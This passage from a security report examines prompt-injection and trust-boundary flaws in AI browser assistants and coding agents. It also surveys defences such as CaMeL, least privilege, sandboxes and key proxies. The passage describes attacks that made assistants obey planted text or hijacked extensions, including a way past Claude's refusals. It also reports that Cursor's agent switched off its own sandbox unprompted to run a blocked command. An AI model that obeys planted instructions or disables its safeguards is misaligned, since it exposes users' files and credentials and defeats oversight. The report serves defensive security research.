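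Its main recommendation is never to let an agent read untrusted data while it can run arbitrary code or reach security-critical systems. The institute addresses this to organisations with safety-critical operations, such as infrastructure operators, and it is sensible for them. Ordinary developers would find it very restrictive, because almost every open-source project contains text written by strangers.

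A developer could instead run the review on a temporary machine that holds no passwords or private files. AI Now objects that sandboxes also have flaws, and cites the one in Claude Code that Anthropic fixed in January 2026. But Friendly Fire did not include an escape from the agent's environment, so on such a machine the attacker's program would have had access only to a copy of the library under review.

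## Chrome's Gemini panel and the browsers built into coding assistants

In January 2026, Google fixed a flaw in Chrome that let a browser extension take over the Gemini assistant in the browser's side panel. The extension altered the assistant's program while Chrome was loading it, which gave the extension access to the camera, the microphone and files on the computer. The attacker didn't have to mislead a model with planted text. Other browser assistants have accepted commands from unauthorized extensions and web pages. In October 2026, Forever Security reported related weaknesses in the browsers built into five coding tools.

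### Page, extension and browser

A browser runs code from thousands of strangers, so it limits what code can do and gives web pages the least access. A page can't read files on the disk or switch on the camera without asking, and the same-origin policy keeps it away from other websites (an origin is roughly a website's address). According to the University of Washington, the policy dates from 1995 and lets someone open an unsafe site in one tab while logged in to a bank in another.

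Browser extensions have more privileges than web pages. An ad blocker, for example, has to see what a page is about to load and block some of it, so the user grants it that power at installation. But the browser doesn't let an extension control other extensions or the browser itself. Unit 42, which found the Gemini flaw, calls this boundary a core part of the browser's security. Without it, any extension could gain all of the browser's powers.

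The browser's own components rank highest, and Google placed the Gemini panel among them so that it could do what users ask. The panel has to read the page to tell someone whether the recipe on the screen can be made without gluten. For longer tasks, it may also need to work in several tabs or open a file.

However, the panel's contents are a web page. Chrome loads the same Gemini app that anyone can open at its usual web address and gives it powers that no page in a tab has. The app therefore had the lowest rank in a tab and the highest in the panel.

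### CVE-2026-0628: an extension inside the Gemini panel

The attacker's code enters through an extension. Unit 42's extension needed only a basic permission to use declarativeNetRequest, a Chrome feature that lets extensions intercept and change web traffic. Ad blockers use it to stop requests that would harm the user's privacy. The researchers used it to insert their JavaScript into the Gemini app as it loaded, and Chrome then ran the altered app in the panel.

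Chrome deliberately allows an extension with this permission to make the same change to the Gemini website in an ordinary tab. The extension gains no special powers there, because Gemini in a tab has no more access to the computer than any other website. In the panel, the altered app could read local files and take screenshots, so the extension gained privileges meant for the browser itself.

Chrome's design fault was letting extensions alter the Gemini app regardless of where it was running. The CVE record, reproduced by GCVE (2026), classifies the weakness as missing authorization in WebView, a component that displays web content inside another program's interface.

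With their altered panel, the researchers switched on the camera and microphone without the user's consent, accessed files and folders on the computer, and took screenshots of tabs showing any HTTPS site. They could also display a phishing page in the panel. This is more dangerous than phishing in a tab because the panel is part of Chrome, so people have less reason to distrust it than an unfamiliar website.

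The attack worked only if the user had a malicious extension installed and opened Gemini by clicking its button. Most people would not have such an extension at any given moment, but Unit 42 notes that attackers have bought or hijacked legitimate extensions and then sent malicious versions to everyone who already had them. An ad blocker bought or hijacked this way might already have the permission the attack needed.

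The extension changed the program around the model and didn't use prompt injection, so Gemini's resistance to planted instructions made no difference. The attacker's code ran inside the panel, not as a program on the operating system, and could use only what Chrome had given the panel. Unit 42 reports that the code could read files, but doesn't report that it could write them or start a program, so the flaw gave an attacker less than the flaws in Copilot and Cursor did. It might still be about as harmful to someone who keeps a list of passwords on the disk, because the attacker could read it.

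INCIBE's *CVE-2026-0628* (2026) gives the flaw a severity score of 8.8, and Google rated it "High". CISA knew of no exploitation when it assessed the flaw on January 8, two days after the record appeared.

Unit 42 reported the flaw to Google on October 23, 2025. Anti-Abuse, a security site, gives the date as November 23, but Unit 42's is more reliable because it discovered the flaw. Google had added Gemini to Chrome only in September, so the researchers found the flaw within weeks. Google released the fix in early January in Chrome 143.0.7499.192. Unit 42 withheld its account until the beginning of March, when *Chrome security flaw enabled spying via Gemini Live assistant* (Paganini, 2026) quoted it at length. Most copies of Chrome would have updated themselves by then.

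The published accounts don't describe the fix, but the wording of the CVE record suggests that Chrome now stops extensions from changing the Gemini app when it loads in the panel, while still letting them change it in a tab. Limiting the block to the panel would be the right choice, because blocking changes to the Gemini website everywhere would have broken legitimate extensions.

Unit 42's parent company, Palo Alto Networks, sells a browser that it says prevents this kind of attack. Malwarebytes' *Chrome flaw let extensions hijack Gemini’s camera, mic, and file access* (2026) recommends keeping Chrome up to date, installing few extensions, and being suspicious if one asks for new permissions after an update.

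### Claude in Chrome trusted an address

Anthropic's Claude in Chrome can also read pages and act on them, but it is an extension, not part of the browser. Zenity Labs' *Claude in Chrome* describes the extension's side panel for the user, the scripts that read and click on web pages, and the background process that coordinates them. The extension works with the accounts the user is logged in to, so anyone who controls it can send the user's email or open their documents without a password.

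Chrome keeps extensions apart, but an extension can choose to accept messages from particular websites. Anthropic's Claude extension accepted them from claude.ai, and the security company LayerX found that any script running on a claude.ai page could send one. Because extensions can add scripts to web pages, a malicious extension could add one to claude.ai and use it to send Claude instructions. LayerX's test extension had requested no special permissions.

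The design fault was that Claude's extension checked where a message came from but not who sent it, so it would follow instructions from anyone able to send a message from a trusted origin.

LayerX used the flaw to share a private Google Drive file with an outsider, copy source code from a private GitHub repository and send email in the user's name. In another test, Claude summarised the user's last five emails, sent the summary to an outside address and deleted the sent message. These attacks took place in online accounts and needed no program on the user's computer.

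The extension sent Claude a written instruction that appeared to come from a legitimate source. Unlike the Gemini attack, this one needed the model to carry out the instruction. The attack is prompt injection under the usual definition, but it would be unusually hard for a model to resist because the instruction arrived through the same channel as legitimate ones.

Claude consistently refused some requests, such as sharing a company's Drive files with outsiders, but the researchers got past those refusals too. The model judged what a button did mainly from the page's text and appearance. The attacker's extension could change both, so the model couldn't reliably protect users from harmful clicks.

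LayerX reported the flaw on April 27, 2026. Anthropic replied the next day that it already knew of the problem and had prepared a fix that removed the part of the extension that received these messages. Version 1.0.70, released on May 6, kept that part and added approvals for sensitive actions. LayerX found that an attacker could still send commands to the extension because it didn't verify the sender. Anthropic did not respond to CyberScoop's request for comment, according to *Flaw in Claude’s Chrome extension*.

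An earlier flaw in the same extension, named ShadowPrompt, didn't require a malicious extension. According to BeyondMachines, a web page could load an outdated component in a hidden frame. The component was made by Arkose Labs, a company that helps websites tell people from bots, and it sat on a subdomain that Claude's extension trusted. The page could make the component run an attacker's JavaScript and so send Claude instructions, and the user only had to visit the page. Anthropic fixed this in version 1.0.41, released on January 15. LayerX's finding three months later shows that the extension still relied on the page's address.

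Anthropic later restricted outside requests, and by July the extension accepted only nine preset tasks. The Hacker News (2026) calls this a real improvement because a page could no longer supply its own instructions. This allowlist limits the damage even if the sender is an impostor. But on May 21, the security company Manifold Security reported two further flaws, and at least one belongs to the same class, a failure to verify that a request comes from the user. According to Techlicious, a malicious extension could use them to obtain data from Gmail, Google Docs and Google Calendar. Neither was fixed in version 1.0.80, which TechRadar dates to July 7.

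LayerX had a commercial interest in these findings, because in February it had announced a product for protecting AI browsers (LayerX, 2026). It claimed there that ordinary browsers resist phishing and other web attacks much better, and called most AI browsers "up to 90% more vulnerable", but didn't describe the test behind that figure. The evidence for the Claude flaw is better, because LayerX explained the fault in detail and Manifold, another company, found a similar weakness in the same part of the extension.

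A hijacked browser assistant can also give an attacker access to the computer itself. Lyons's *Anthropic won't fix a Claude Dispatch flaw* describes a weakness that lets an extension with control of one Claude product make another, Claude Desktop, run code on the same computer or on a different one signed in to the same Claude account. Anthropic had known of the problem since May and had not fixed it when Lyons wrote. The flaw is again one of misplaced trust between components, but unlike the Gemini flaw, it allows code execution on the host.

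### Comet, and assistants that obey the page

Perplexity took a third approach with Comet, a full browser with a built-in assistant. AI Central, a newsletter, reports that Comet can make purchases, send email and manage calendars through the owner's accounts, and that Samsung now installs it on the Galaxy S26 phone. The newsletter also describes a November 2025 dispute over a local interface in Comet that had system-level access. Perplexity later disabled the interface without announcing it. Browsers normally have no such interface, because anyone who gained control of it could bypass the limits that separate web content from the operating system.

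In August 2026, the security company Zenity showed that text on a web page could control Comet as well as Claude in Chrome, Gemini, ChatGPT Atlas and Copilot in Microsoft Edge. Callahan reports for the news site Forkast that the user didn't have to click or download anything, and the assistant only had to visit the page. This is ordinary indirect prompt injection, but against an assistant logged in to the user's other accounts.

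Some vendors made changes, while others told Zenity that the behaviour was intended. Notebookcheck reports that Perplexity blocked Comet's access to the file system and that Zenity bypassed the block twice. Zenity's co-founder Michael Bargury says "This is not a bug we can patch away", arguing that an assistant dismantles the same-origin policy when it reasons across several sites in one session.

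Bargury is right about the mechanism. The same-origin policy stops one site's script from reading another site's page, but it does not stop an assistant that reads both pages from carrying information between them. His conclusion is too general, though. In *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy*, Roesner and Kohlbrenner (2026) examined seven such browsers and found that they differ widely in how they let the assistant handle web content. Vendors could therefore choose more restrictive designs, though the assistant would then be less useful. Kohlbrenner still thinks these products "aren't ready for the public".

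The security company Trail of Bits came to a similar view from its own attacks. *Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities* (2026) identifies inadequate isolation as the root cause in several browsers. The company compares its attacks to cross-site scripting, in which an attacker's script runs as part of a trusted site, and cross-site request forgery, in which a hostile page makes the victim's browser send requests in the victim's name. Web developers spent years building defences against both. The comparison suits the Claude flaws well because cross-site scripting defeats a message check based only on the website's address.

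| Assistant | What gave the orders | Design fault | Did the model have to comply? | Fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini in Chrome | An extension that altered the app | Chrome let extensions change a privileged component | No | Chrome 143.0.7499.192 |
| Claude in Chrome, January 2026 | A web page | The extension trusted a subdomain with a vulnerable component | Yes | 1.0.41 |
| Claude in Chrome, April 2026 | Another extension | The extension trusted every script on claude.ai | Yes | Partial in 1.0.70 |
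| Five assistants tested by Zenity | Text on a web page | The assistant read hostile content while it held the user's logins | Yes | Differs between vendors |

Google could fix the Gemini flaw completely because Chrome already had a rule about what extensions may alter, and Google only had to apply it in one more place. Anthropic could also fix its flaw completely, by verifying the sender of each message. Zenity's attack is much harder to fix because the assistant is supposed to read web pages, and checking the sender doesn't remove malicious instructions from a page.

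### Why a coding assistant has a browser

Several coding tools include a small browser so that developers and the agents helping them can see the website they are building. The browser in Anthropic's Claude Code can also open documentation sites and issue trackers, and Claude can click and type in them, according to The Decoder's *Claude Code now has a built-in browser*. For protection, the browser starts without any saved logins, classifiers screen what Claude does on outside sites, and a company can restrict the browser to an allowlist of sites or turn it off.

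An attack like Zenity's can do less damage in a browser without logins. But the browser is built into a program that can read and write the developer's files and run commands, so the more serious danger is that a page could escape the browser and gain access to the tool.

Researchers had been looking at these browsers for about a year. In October 2025, OX Security reported that Cursor and the related editor Windsurf contained an outdated version of Chromium, the software Chrome is built on, with at least 94 known vulnerabilities. OX's demonstration only crashed the browser, but some flaws of that type can lead to code execution. A month later, Knostic described how a rogue MCP server could replace pages in Cursor's browser with the attacker's own.

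Google's Antigravity also came with a browser, which made it an attractive target, according to sudi's *RCE in Google Antigravity*. The editor ran a local service that accepted only requests that carried a secret token. The developers had added the token after one of sudi's colleagues found DNS rebinding flaws, the type that later affected Paperclip. Google paid sudi $10,000 for reporting a new route to code execution.

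### EMBRACE: three rules that five products loosened

Forever Security studied Cursor, GitHub Copilot, Codex, VS Code and Claude Desktop. It calls the results EMBRACE, for "embedded browser trusted like a real one", and Help Net Security's *Researchers broke the browsers built into VS Code, Cursor, Copilot, Codex* reports them. Gal Weizman wrote up the research. Anti-Abuse says a Unit 42 researcher named Gal Weizman found the Gemini flaw, so both discoveries are probably his.

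An ordinary browser treats every page as hostile and follows three rules:

- A page can't run commands on the computer.
- A local file that the browser opens can't read the user's other files.
- Only the browser itself writes the address bar.

The vendors had loosened restrictions in their built-in browsers so that the agent could preview a project or read a tab's contents. Forever found that one of the rules no longer held in each of the five products.

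Forever made a web page with a button labelled "Start setup" and hid a command for **Cursor**'s agent behind it. The agent asked the developer for permission to run the command, which the developer could give by pressing Enter once. Cursor's sandbox then blocked the command. The agent switched the sandbox off and tried again, although nothing on the page had told it to, and the command opened the calculator on the host.

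This was the only one of the five attacks that ran a program on the computer, and whether it succeeded depended on the model. Help Net Security says it didn't work every time but gives no success rate. More troubling, the agent removed the sandbox after it had worked. A sandbox that the agent can remove when it gets in the way is more like a default setting than a safeguard. Weizman says Forever saw agents do the same in its research on the planted AGENTS.md file, in that case without asking permission.

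Forever told Cursor about the flaw on September 10, and Cursor patched it on October 1 without replying to the researchers.

**GitHub Copilot** broke the rule about the address bar. A page could tell the app which address it was on, and the app checked only that it looked like a web address. Forever's page claimed to be GitHub's login page and showed a fake login form under GitHub's real address. Copilot's agent also received the false address in its list of open tabs, so neither the developer nor the model had the page's real address. The design flaw resembles the one in Claude's extension because the app trusted a party's own claim about its identity.

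No code ran on the computer in this test, but a developer who typed in a password would have given the attacker access to their source code. GitHub fixed the flaw in Copilot 1.1.29 on October 13, before Forever had filed a report, so GitHub or somebody else must have found it independently.

**Claude Desktop, Codex and VS Code** broke the rule about local files by letting a single HTML file in a project read files elsewhere on the disk. On Forever's own machine, the test collected login keys for other computers, npm tokens and private settings files, and sent them to an outside server. As with the Gemini panel, the attacker's code stayed inside a browser component and did not run any programs on the operating system. An attacker with a developer's login keys may not need to, because the keys give access to the company's servers and code repositories.

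Codex and VS Code had no fix as of October 29. Weizman advises teams that use them to find the list of trusted projects in each machine's configuration and check the HTML files in those projects.

### The flaw in Claude's preview pane

Anthropic has fixed what is probably the same problem in Claude Desktop, after a report from Noma Labs, the research group of Noma Security. Noma Labs found the flaw, which it named SneakPeek, in the pane that displays HTML files when Claude reads or edits them. Cybernews' *Claude Code's preview pane could leak your secrets* describes how an attacker could hide JavaScript in an HTML test coverage report and publish it in an ordinary-looking repository. A developer might then ask Claude to review the report.

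The pane had three defences. It blocked scripts, isolated the displayed page from other content, and filtered what the page could load. Cybersecurity360's *SneakPeek* explains how an attacker could get past them by making the report larger than 256 KB. Claude Desktop loaded smaller HTML files in a way that prevented their scripts from running, but it saved larger ones to a temporary file and opened that file directly. The block on scripts and the filter on local files did not work as intended for files opened this way.

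Antigravity's file search had similarly bypassed that editor's strict mode. In both products, the developers had written a sound protection and then built a second path that didn't go through it. Such gaps are hard to notice in testing because the attack fails when a tester tries it with a small file or a shell command.

SneakPeek also didn't need the model to do anything unusual. The developer asked Claude to look at a report, and when Claude did, the application ran the script. AutoJack, the attack on AutoGen Studio, worked on the same principle.

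Anthropic rated the flaw 8.7 out of 10 under CVSS 4.0, a score calculated differently from those for the Gemini panel and most of the other flaws. Its first patch closed the direct route to local files, but Noma found another. Anthropic closed that one too, and version 1.30096.1 contains the complete fix. Cybersecurity360 dates the fix to August.

| Product | Rule that failed | What the test achieved | Status on October 29, 2026 |
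|---|---|---|---|
| Cursor | Pages can't run commands | Opened the calculator on the host | Fixed October 1 |
| GitHub Copilot | Only the browser writes the address bar | Showed GitHub's address above a fake login form | Fixed October 13 in 1.1.29 |
| Claude Desktop | Local files can't read other files | Read files across the disk | Not listed as open, and probably fixed with SneakPeek |
| Codex | Local files can't read other files | Read files across the disk | No fix, and no reply since July 27 |
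| VS Code | Local files can't read other files | Read files across the disk | No fix, and Microsoft declined the report |

### Does a "trust this folder" prompt protect anyone?

Microsoft and Anthropic both declined Forever's reports because their tools ask developers whether they trust a project folder, and the attack works only if the developer says yes. Weizman told Help Net Security that everyone says yes because an AI coding tool is unusable in an untrusted project, and that in practice "that prompt provides zero protection to the user."

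The companies reasonably argue that a developer who trusts a folder is agreeing to let the editor run the programs in it. A hostile project that can start a program can already read the whole disk, so it doesn't need a flaw in the browser. On this view, Forever describes a complicated way to do something the developer had already allowed.

Vendors have answered other reports similarly. In February 2026, LayerX published a flaw in Claude Desktop Extensions, which are add-ons that connect Claude to other software. Text from a low-risk source could lead Claude to use a high-risk tool and run code on the host. Anthropic replied, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *New Zero-Click Flaw in Claude Desktop Extensions, Anthropic Declines Fix*, that the user must have intentionally installed these tools and allowed them to run without prompts. It compared them to any other third-party software. Cursor,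 according to Paz's *CursorJacking*, acknowledged a flaw that exposed stored credentials to any add-on in the editor, but held users responsible for defining their own trust boundary.

Trusting a folder is not quite the same as installing an add-on, however. Someone who installs an add-on has chosen a particular piece of software and can find out who made it, whereas trusting a folder means accepting every file in it, usually before reading any of them. That trust often extends to files that arrive later, as with Codex and the Downloads folder.

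The argument that trust covers everything is also weaker for a document than for a program. A developer who trusts a project expects its tests to run when they start them, but doesn't expect a report to copy their login keys when they open it. An ordinary browser would have prevented that. The vendors removed this protection when they built their own browsers, so it seems unfair to blame the developer for clicking.

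Anthropic's conduct supports this. It declined the report Forever filed on July 23 but accepted the one Noma Security filed the next day. If Noma's report was about SneakPeek, as seems likely, Anthropic later treated the flaw as highly severe. The two reports may have differed in a way that matters, since the pane in Noma's attack opened by itself when Claude handled the file, while Forever's attack needed the developer to click. But both attacks started from a trusted project, and if trusting the project were enough to dismiss a report, Anthropic would have had no reason to fix either flaw.

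Weizman's "zero protection" goes too far in the other direction. The prompt helps people who choose restricted mode so they can read an unfamiliar project without running anything, and it gives careful companies a setting to enforce. Weizman doesn't say how many developers refuse to trust a folder, and Forever benefits commercially if people think the built-in protections are useless. Microsoft and Anthropic haven't published a figure either, though both could presumably measure it. If, as Weizman plausibly claims, nearly everyone who uses an agent clicks "Trust", the prompt mainly affects who is blamed after an attack.

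The question matters more for agents than it did for editors, because a person could still read source code in restricted mode with some loss of convenience, but an agent that can't run anything loses most of its value. At the prompt, developers must therefore choose between the tool and their safety when they have already decided to use the tool. Separate permissions would give them a better choice. A developer could let a project run its tests without letting a page in that project read the rest of the disk, which few developers would have any reason to allow.

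## Defences that do not depend on the model refusing

Separate permissions for a project's tests and its web pages would protect a developer even if the model obeyed an attacker. Several other defences also work without the model refusing. Some prevent an attacker's text from determining the agent's actions, some restrict the input a tool accepts, and others limit what a program can access once it runs.

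### CaMeL: planning before reading

Google DeepMind's CaMeL (2025) separates the attacker's text from the model's tool calls. It builds on a 2023 proposal by the programmer Simon Willison to split an agent into two models. A privileged model chooses the actions without ever reading untrusted text, which is left to a quarantined model that has no tools.

Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, give a small example in which an agent finds Bob's email address in a chat channel and sends him a message about a meeting. CaMeL would handle it as follows:

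1. The privileged model reads the user's request and writes a plan in a restricted form of Python. The plan is to read the channel, extract Bob's address and send the message.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the plan. It fetches the channel's messages and stores them in a variable without showing them to the privileged model.
3. The quarantined model reads the messages and returns an address.
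4. The interpreter tags the address with where it came from and who may read it.
5. Before the interpreter sends the message, a policy (a short Python function) examines the tool, its arguments and their tags, and allows or refuses the call.

If an attacker posts a message in the channel telling AI assistants to run a program, the program doesn't run, because the plan has no step for running programs. Untrusted data can influence which of the plan's existing branches the interpreter follows, but it can't add a new one. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) calls this property control-flow integrity, a term from older work on software security.

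The attacker could instead post a false address for Bob. If the quarantined model returned it, the plan would send the message there. A policy against sending messages to addresses from untrusted sources would prevent this, but it would also block the legitimate task, because Bob's real address comes from the same channel. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), a formal study of such systems, notes that these systems often relax their own guarantee to stay usable, and that reviewers should examine where they do so.

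On AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office tools, CaMeL was much more secure than defences that filter the available tools, mark untrusted text or repeat the user's instructions after it. Peters-Gill and colleagues describe the resulting drop in completed tasks as comparatively modest. The size of the drop probably depends on how strict the policies are. In the false-data tests by Choi and colleagues, a defence that strictly limited the use of untrusted data more than halved the share of completed tasks.

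CaMeL is poorly suited to tasks whose steps depend on what the agent reads. A user can't simply ask it to do whatever a colleague's email requests, because the privileged model has to plan the actions without seeing the email. This is a serious limitation for coding agents, because a programmer who is debugging usually decides what to try next after reading an error message.

### Two successors from 2026

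CaMeL checks each tool call just before it happens, so an agent may do a lot of work before a policy stops it. Nikolaou and colleagues give the example of a security team that requires approval before an agent disconnects a computer from the network. If the plan has no approval step, the agent might investigate an alert at length and fail only when it tries to disconnect the computer.

Their system, CaMeLoT, checks the plan before any tool runs. It converts the plan into a finite-state machine, which represents the possible routes through it, and tests those routes against rules written in temporal logic. The approval rule is:

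Always(isolated(host) ⇒ IR_approval(host, isolation))

Under this rule, the agent may isolate a host only if the incident response team has approved it. If some route breaks the rule, the checker returns that route and the privileged model can revise the plan. CaMeLoT can also require that something eventually happens, for example that every open incident ticket gets closed. CaMeL's policies cannot naturally express this kind of requirement.

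CaMeLoT may reject a safe plan because it uses a simplified model of loops. Rules that depend on actual values, such as a particular recipient, still can't be checked until the plan runs. CaMeLoT also needs a plan to check, so it doesn't help much with debugging.

*Twin Agent* (2026) takes a different approach that might suit such work better. An "Explore Agent" reads the untrusted material, such as a bug report, and sends limited hints to a "Safe Agent", which performs the privileged actions and can respond to what the Explore Agent found. But a hint based on an attacker's text may still carry some of the attacker's influence, so the protection depends on how tightly the system limits the hints.

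### Tools that accept only what the task needs

Developers can also block an attack between the model's tool call and the sink. *Agent Operating Systems (AOS)* (2026) recommends treating a model's output as a proposal that must pass fixed checks before anything runs. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) says the software around the model should determine which tools a task requires and offer only those. For a research task, the model might get tools for finding documents and writing notes, but none for sending messages or deploying software.

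Microsoft's fixes for Semantic Kernel followed both principles. They restricted what a search filter could contain and withdrew a tool that the model should not have had. The drawback is that somebody has to decide in advance what each task needs. As with MS-Agent's shell commands, an allowlist protects a general coding agent less than it protects an agent with a narrow job.

Limiting an agent's privileges has some experimental support. According to *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026), a system called Progent reduced the success rate of indirect injections from 39.9% to 1.0% on AgentDojo and from 70.3% to 3.9% on another benchmark. These rates may not hold against an attacker who designs an attack around Progent's rules.

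Checking arguments is difficult. Amazon's Bedrock AgentCore runs agents' code in a sandbox, and its software development kit includes a function that installs Python packages by name. Infosecurity Magazine's *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Flaws Could Expose AWS Credentials* describes how researchers at BeyondTrust, a security company, got past this function's checks twice. An attacker could supply the package name directly or plant it in something the agent read.

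The function originally checked package names against a blocklist of characters, but a crafted name could pass the check and run as a command in the sandbox's shell. Amazon replaced the blocklist with a stricter rule in version 1.6.1. BeyondTrust found that an attacker could still get a command past this rule by putting it in the part of a Python package name that lists optional extras. Amazon fixed that flaw in version 1.18.1 and advised customers not to give the function untrusted or model-generated names.

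A stricter rule is still fragile if the program then builds a shell command from the text. It would be safer to pass the name to the installer purely as data, as Antigravity needed to do with its search term.

Attackers can often bypass command blocklists. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (Rashidi, 2026) describes a study of 1,709 blocklists collected from GitHub. Between 69.0% and 98.6% of them were vulnerable, depending on the type of bypass.

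Even a perfect check on an argument's form can't show whether its value is a good choice. The malicious package function-color, for example, had a valid package name. To stop an agent from installing it, the developer would need a list of approved packages and someone to keep the list up to date.

### Untrusted text, private data and outside actions

A well-known design rule is that an unsupervised agent should not combine untrusted input, access to sensitive data and the ability to act on the outside world. Willison calls a combination of this kind the "lethal trifecta". Even if the model obeys planted text, an agent restricted in this way lacks something it would need to steal data.

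Hackread's *Docker Fixes ‘Ask Gordon’ AI Flaw That Enabled Metadata-Based Attacks* describes a flaw in Ask Gordon, Docker's AI assistant. Pillar Security found that an attacker could plant instructions in the description of a Docker Hub repository that could make Gordon collect the user's chat history and build logs and send them to the attacker's server. If Gordon had been unable to contact outside servers, it could have read the same instructions without leaking anything.

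Applying the rule takes more care when the danger is code execution. Noma Labs found another flaw in Ask Gordon, in which a label on a Docker image could make the assistant call a tool that ran commands with the user's Docker privileges. An attacker could run code with only planted text and a powerful tool. Docker fixed both flaws in version 4.50.0 in November 2025, according to The Hacker News' *Docker Fixes Critical Ask Gordon AI Flaw Allowing Code Execution* (2026). Code can usually read files and open network connections, so a developer who gives an agent a shell should assume the agent can reach everything the shell can.

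An agent may also gain powers indirectly. Cline's issue-sorting agent had few permissions, but it shared a cache with a job that held release credentials. GitLab warns of a similar problem with network allowlists, where an agent that takes over a permitted service can use that service's connections. A list of an agent's powers should therefore include the systems it can influence as well as the tools it can call.

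The support for this rule comes from cases like these, which don't show how many attacks it would prevent in practice. The rule can also exclude useful work. An assistant that answers email has to read strangers' messages, see private correspondence and send replies, so it can follow the rule only under supervision. Supervision takes time and attention, and Rashidi cites a review that found users caught between approval fatigue and uncontrolled autonomy. The approval layer tested with OpenClaw was not tried with human operators.

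### What a sandbox shares with the host

Isolation addresses the last step of the attack by limiting what the attacker's code can do to the host. Its effectiveness depends mainly on which parts of the host the code can still reach. Programs use requests called system calls to have the kernel do things such as open files, and an attacker who exploits a flaw in the host's kernel may be able to take over the whole machine.

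A container gives a program its own view of files and processes but shares the host's kernel. A userspace kernel sits between the program and the host's kernel, handling most requests itself and making a smaller set of requests to the host. A micro virtual machine (microVM) has its own kernel, and a program on the host provides its virtual hardware. A system-call filter, which is an allowlist of the requests a process may make, can add protection to any of these designs, including by restricting the program that runs a virtual machine.

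*AI Code Sandboxes* (Andronchik and Lokhmakov, 2026) compared five products with their default settings on a Linux server. One test covered 14 kernel features that attackers have used to gain privileges or escape from containers.

| Product | Type of isolation | Kernel the agent's code uses | System-call filter on the isolating program | Risky features reachable, of 14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gVisor | Userspace kernel | gVisor's substitute | Allows 84 calls | 5 |
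| E2B | MicroVM | Its own | Allows 55 calls | 7 |
| microsandbox | MicroVM | Its own | None | 11 |
| Daytona | Container | The host's | None | 11 |
| Arrakis | MicroVM | Its own | On 32 of 33 threads | 12 |

The type of isolation alone doesn't determine how many features sandboxed code can reach, since the three microVM products range from seven to 12. Arrakis has the highest count partly because code in its sandbox can reach Linux's virtualisation interface. But this doesn't make Arrakis less secure than Daytona. A reachable feature isn't necessarily exploitable, and an attacker who exploits a flaw to control a virtual machine's kernel doesn't automatically control the host. Code in Daytona's container already runs on the host's kernel. Andronchik and Lokhmakov deliberately give no overall ranking.

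Keeping isolation software up to date may matter as much as its design. The makers of this software usually had a fix ready when a flaw became public, but some products built on it took more than 471 days to adopt a new version. E2B's default self-hosted setup had kept the same version of its microVM software for 399 days. CrewAI recommends both E2B and Daytona as replacements for its old code interpreter, so its users should check what those products include and how often they receive updates.

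microsandbox's isolation software has no published CVEs, but this is weak evidence of safety because its developers do not test it with fuzzing, a method that feeds a program large numbers of unusual inputs to find flaws. The study also covers only an operator running untrusted code on its own servers. It doesn't cover attacks between customers on a shared service or attacks on the software that manages the sandboxes.

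Sandboxes may also fail to start. If the sandbox isn't available, GitLab's Duo Agent Platform runs the agent's job without protection and logs a warning. This resembles CrewAI's silent fallback to a weaker sandbox. GitLab 19.6 added a setting that makes the job fail instead, but the company says it can't guarantee complete isolation for projects that supply their own container image, because the image may contain a different copy of the sandbox program.

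A working sandbox doesn't protect the host from programs that later run files the agent wrote inside it. It also doesn't protect secrets that the agent is allowed to use.

### Keys that stay outside the sandbox

An agent often needs a key to use a model or download private code. If the key is in the sandbox, an attacker's code may be able to steal it without escaping. In BeyondTrust's attack on AgentCore, the virtual machine's isolation held, but the code could read temporary credentials for Amazon's cloud services. In April 2026, Daytona (2026) told customers whose sandboxes had allowed administrator access to replace their API keys, after a researcher reported that attackers could obtain them.

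Docker Sandboxes runs a coding agent in a microVM and keeps the keys on the host. The agent sends its requests with a placeholder where the key should be. A proxy on the host, which relays network traffic, replaces the placeholder with the real key. An attacker who controls the agent can't simply read the key, but the developer must rely on the proxy to send it only to the right place.

On November 30, 2026, Docker fixed CVE-2026-136998, a flaw in this arrangement. Endor Labs' *CVE-2026-136998*, published the same day, explains that an attacker could steal keys through an agent kit, a packaged configuration for an agent. Endor Labs sells tools for governing coding agents, but Docker's CVE record confirms the flaw.

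A kit lists the services that need keys and the web domains to which the proxy should send them. When a developer approved a kit's request, Docker recorded the approved domains. But before sending a key, the proxy checked only that the developer had approved the service. It then used the domains listed in the kit's current version without comparing them with the record. An attacker could therefore publish a harmless kit, wait for approval and change the domains in an update.

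Peyton Kennedy of Endor Labs tested this with a dummy Anthropic key. He approved a kit that could send the key only to Anthropic, then replaced the kit with a version that named a test server on his own machine. Docker showed no new approval prompt when he next created a sandbox, and the proxy sent the dummy key to the test server.

In this attack, a trusted program on the host leaked the key. No model had to follow planted text, and no code escaped from the virtual machine, so a stronger virtual machine would have made no difference. The Hacker News' *Docker Sandboxes Flaw Lets Malicious AI Agent Kit Updates Steal Developers' API* (2026) reports that stored keys are global by default, so one malicious kit could obtain a key that every sandbox on the machine used.

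Version 0.43.0, released on September 15, introduced the flaw along with the system meant to obtain the developer's consent. The flaw affected 13 built-in services, including OpenAI, GitHub and Google, although Kennedy tested only Anthropic's. Version 0.55.0 makes the proxy enforce the approved destinations. According to IT之家's *请升级：Docker 沙箱曝泄密漏洞，影响 OpenAI、GitHub 等 AI 服务*, the new version also treats an approval as missing if it has no recorded destination. This is a good choice because the key is no longer sent when the record is incomplete.

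Kennedy scores the flaw 8.2 under CVSS 3.1 and 6.9 under CVSS 4.0, while Docker scores it 5.6 under CVSS 4.0. They disagree about whether the base score should include harm to the account that the key opens. For a developer, that harm is the main consequence. An attacker could use a stolen GitHub token to change source code, or a stolen AI key to run up charges.

Nobody has reported an attack that used the flaw, but Docker's log recorded only that it had allowed a connection, not that the proxy had added a key. Developers who used third-party kits between September and November therefore can't use that log to rule out theft. PCQuest advises replacing any key that may have leaked and checking billing records and repository activity.

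Even when the proxy works properly, a hijacked agent can misuse a key without seeing it. For example, the agent can send a harmful request to GitHub, and the proxy will attach the token because GitHub is an approved destination. Developers can reduce the damage by using keys that have few permissions and expire quickly.

### Defences that researchers study separately

The Docker flaw involved isolation, access control and a change made after approval. According to Rashidi's July 2026 survey of 39 papers on the security of agents' execution environments, researchers have mostly studied these subjects separately. The survey sorts the papers into 17 categories. Five papers cover isolation and six cover access control, but none of them tests an isolation system and an access-control system against the same attacks.

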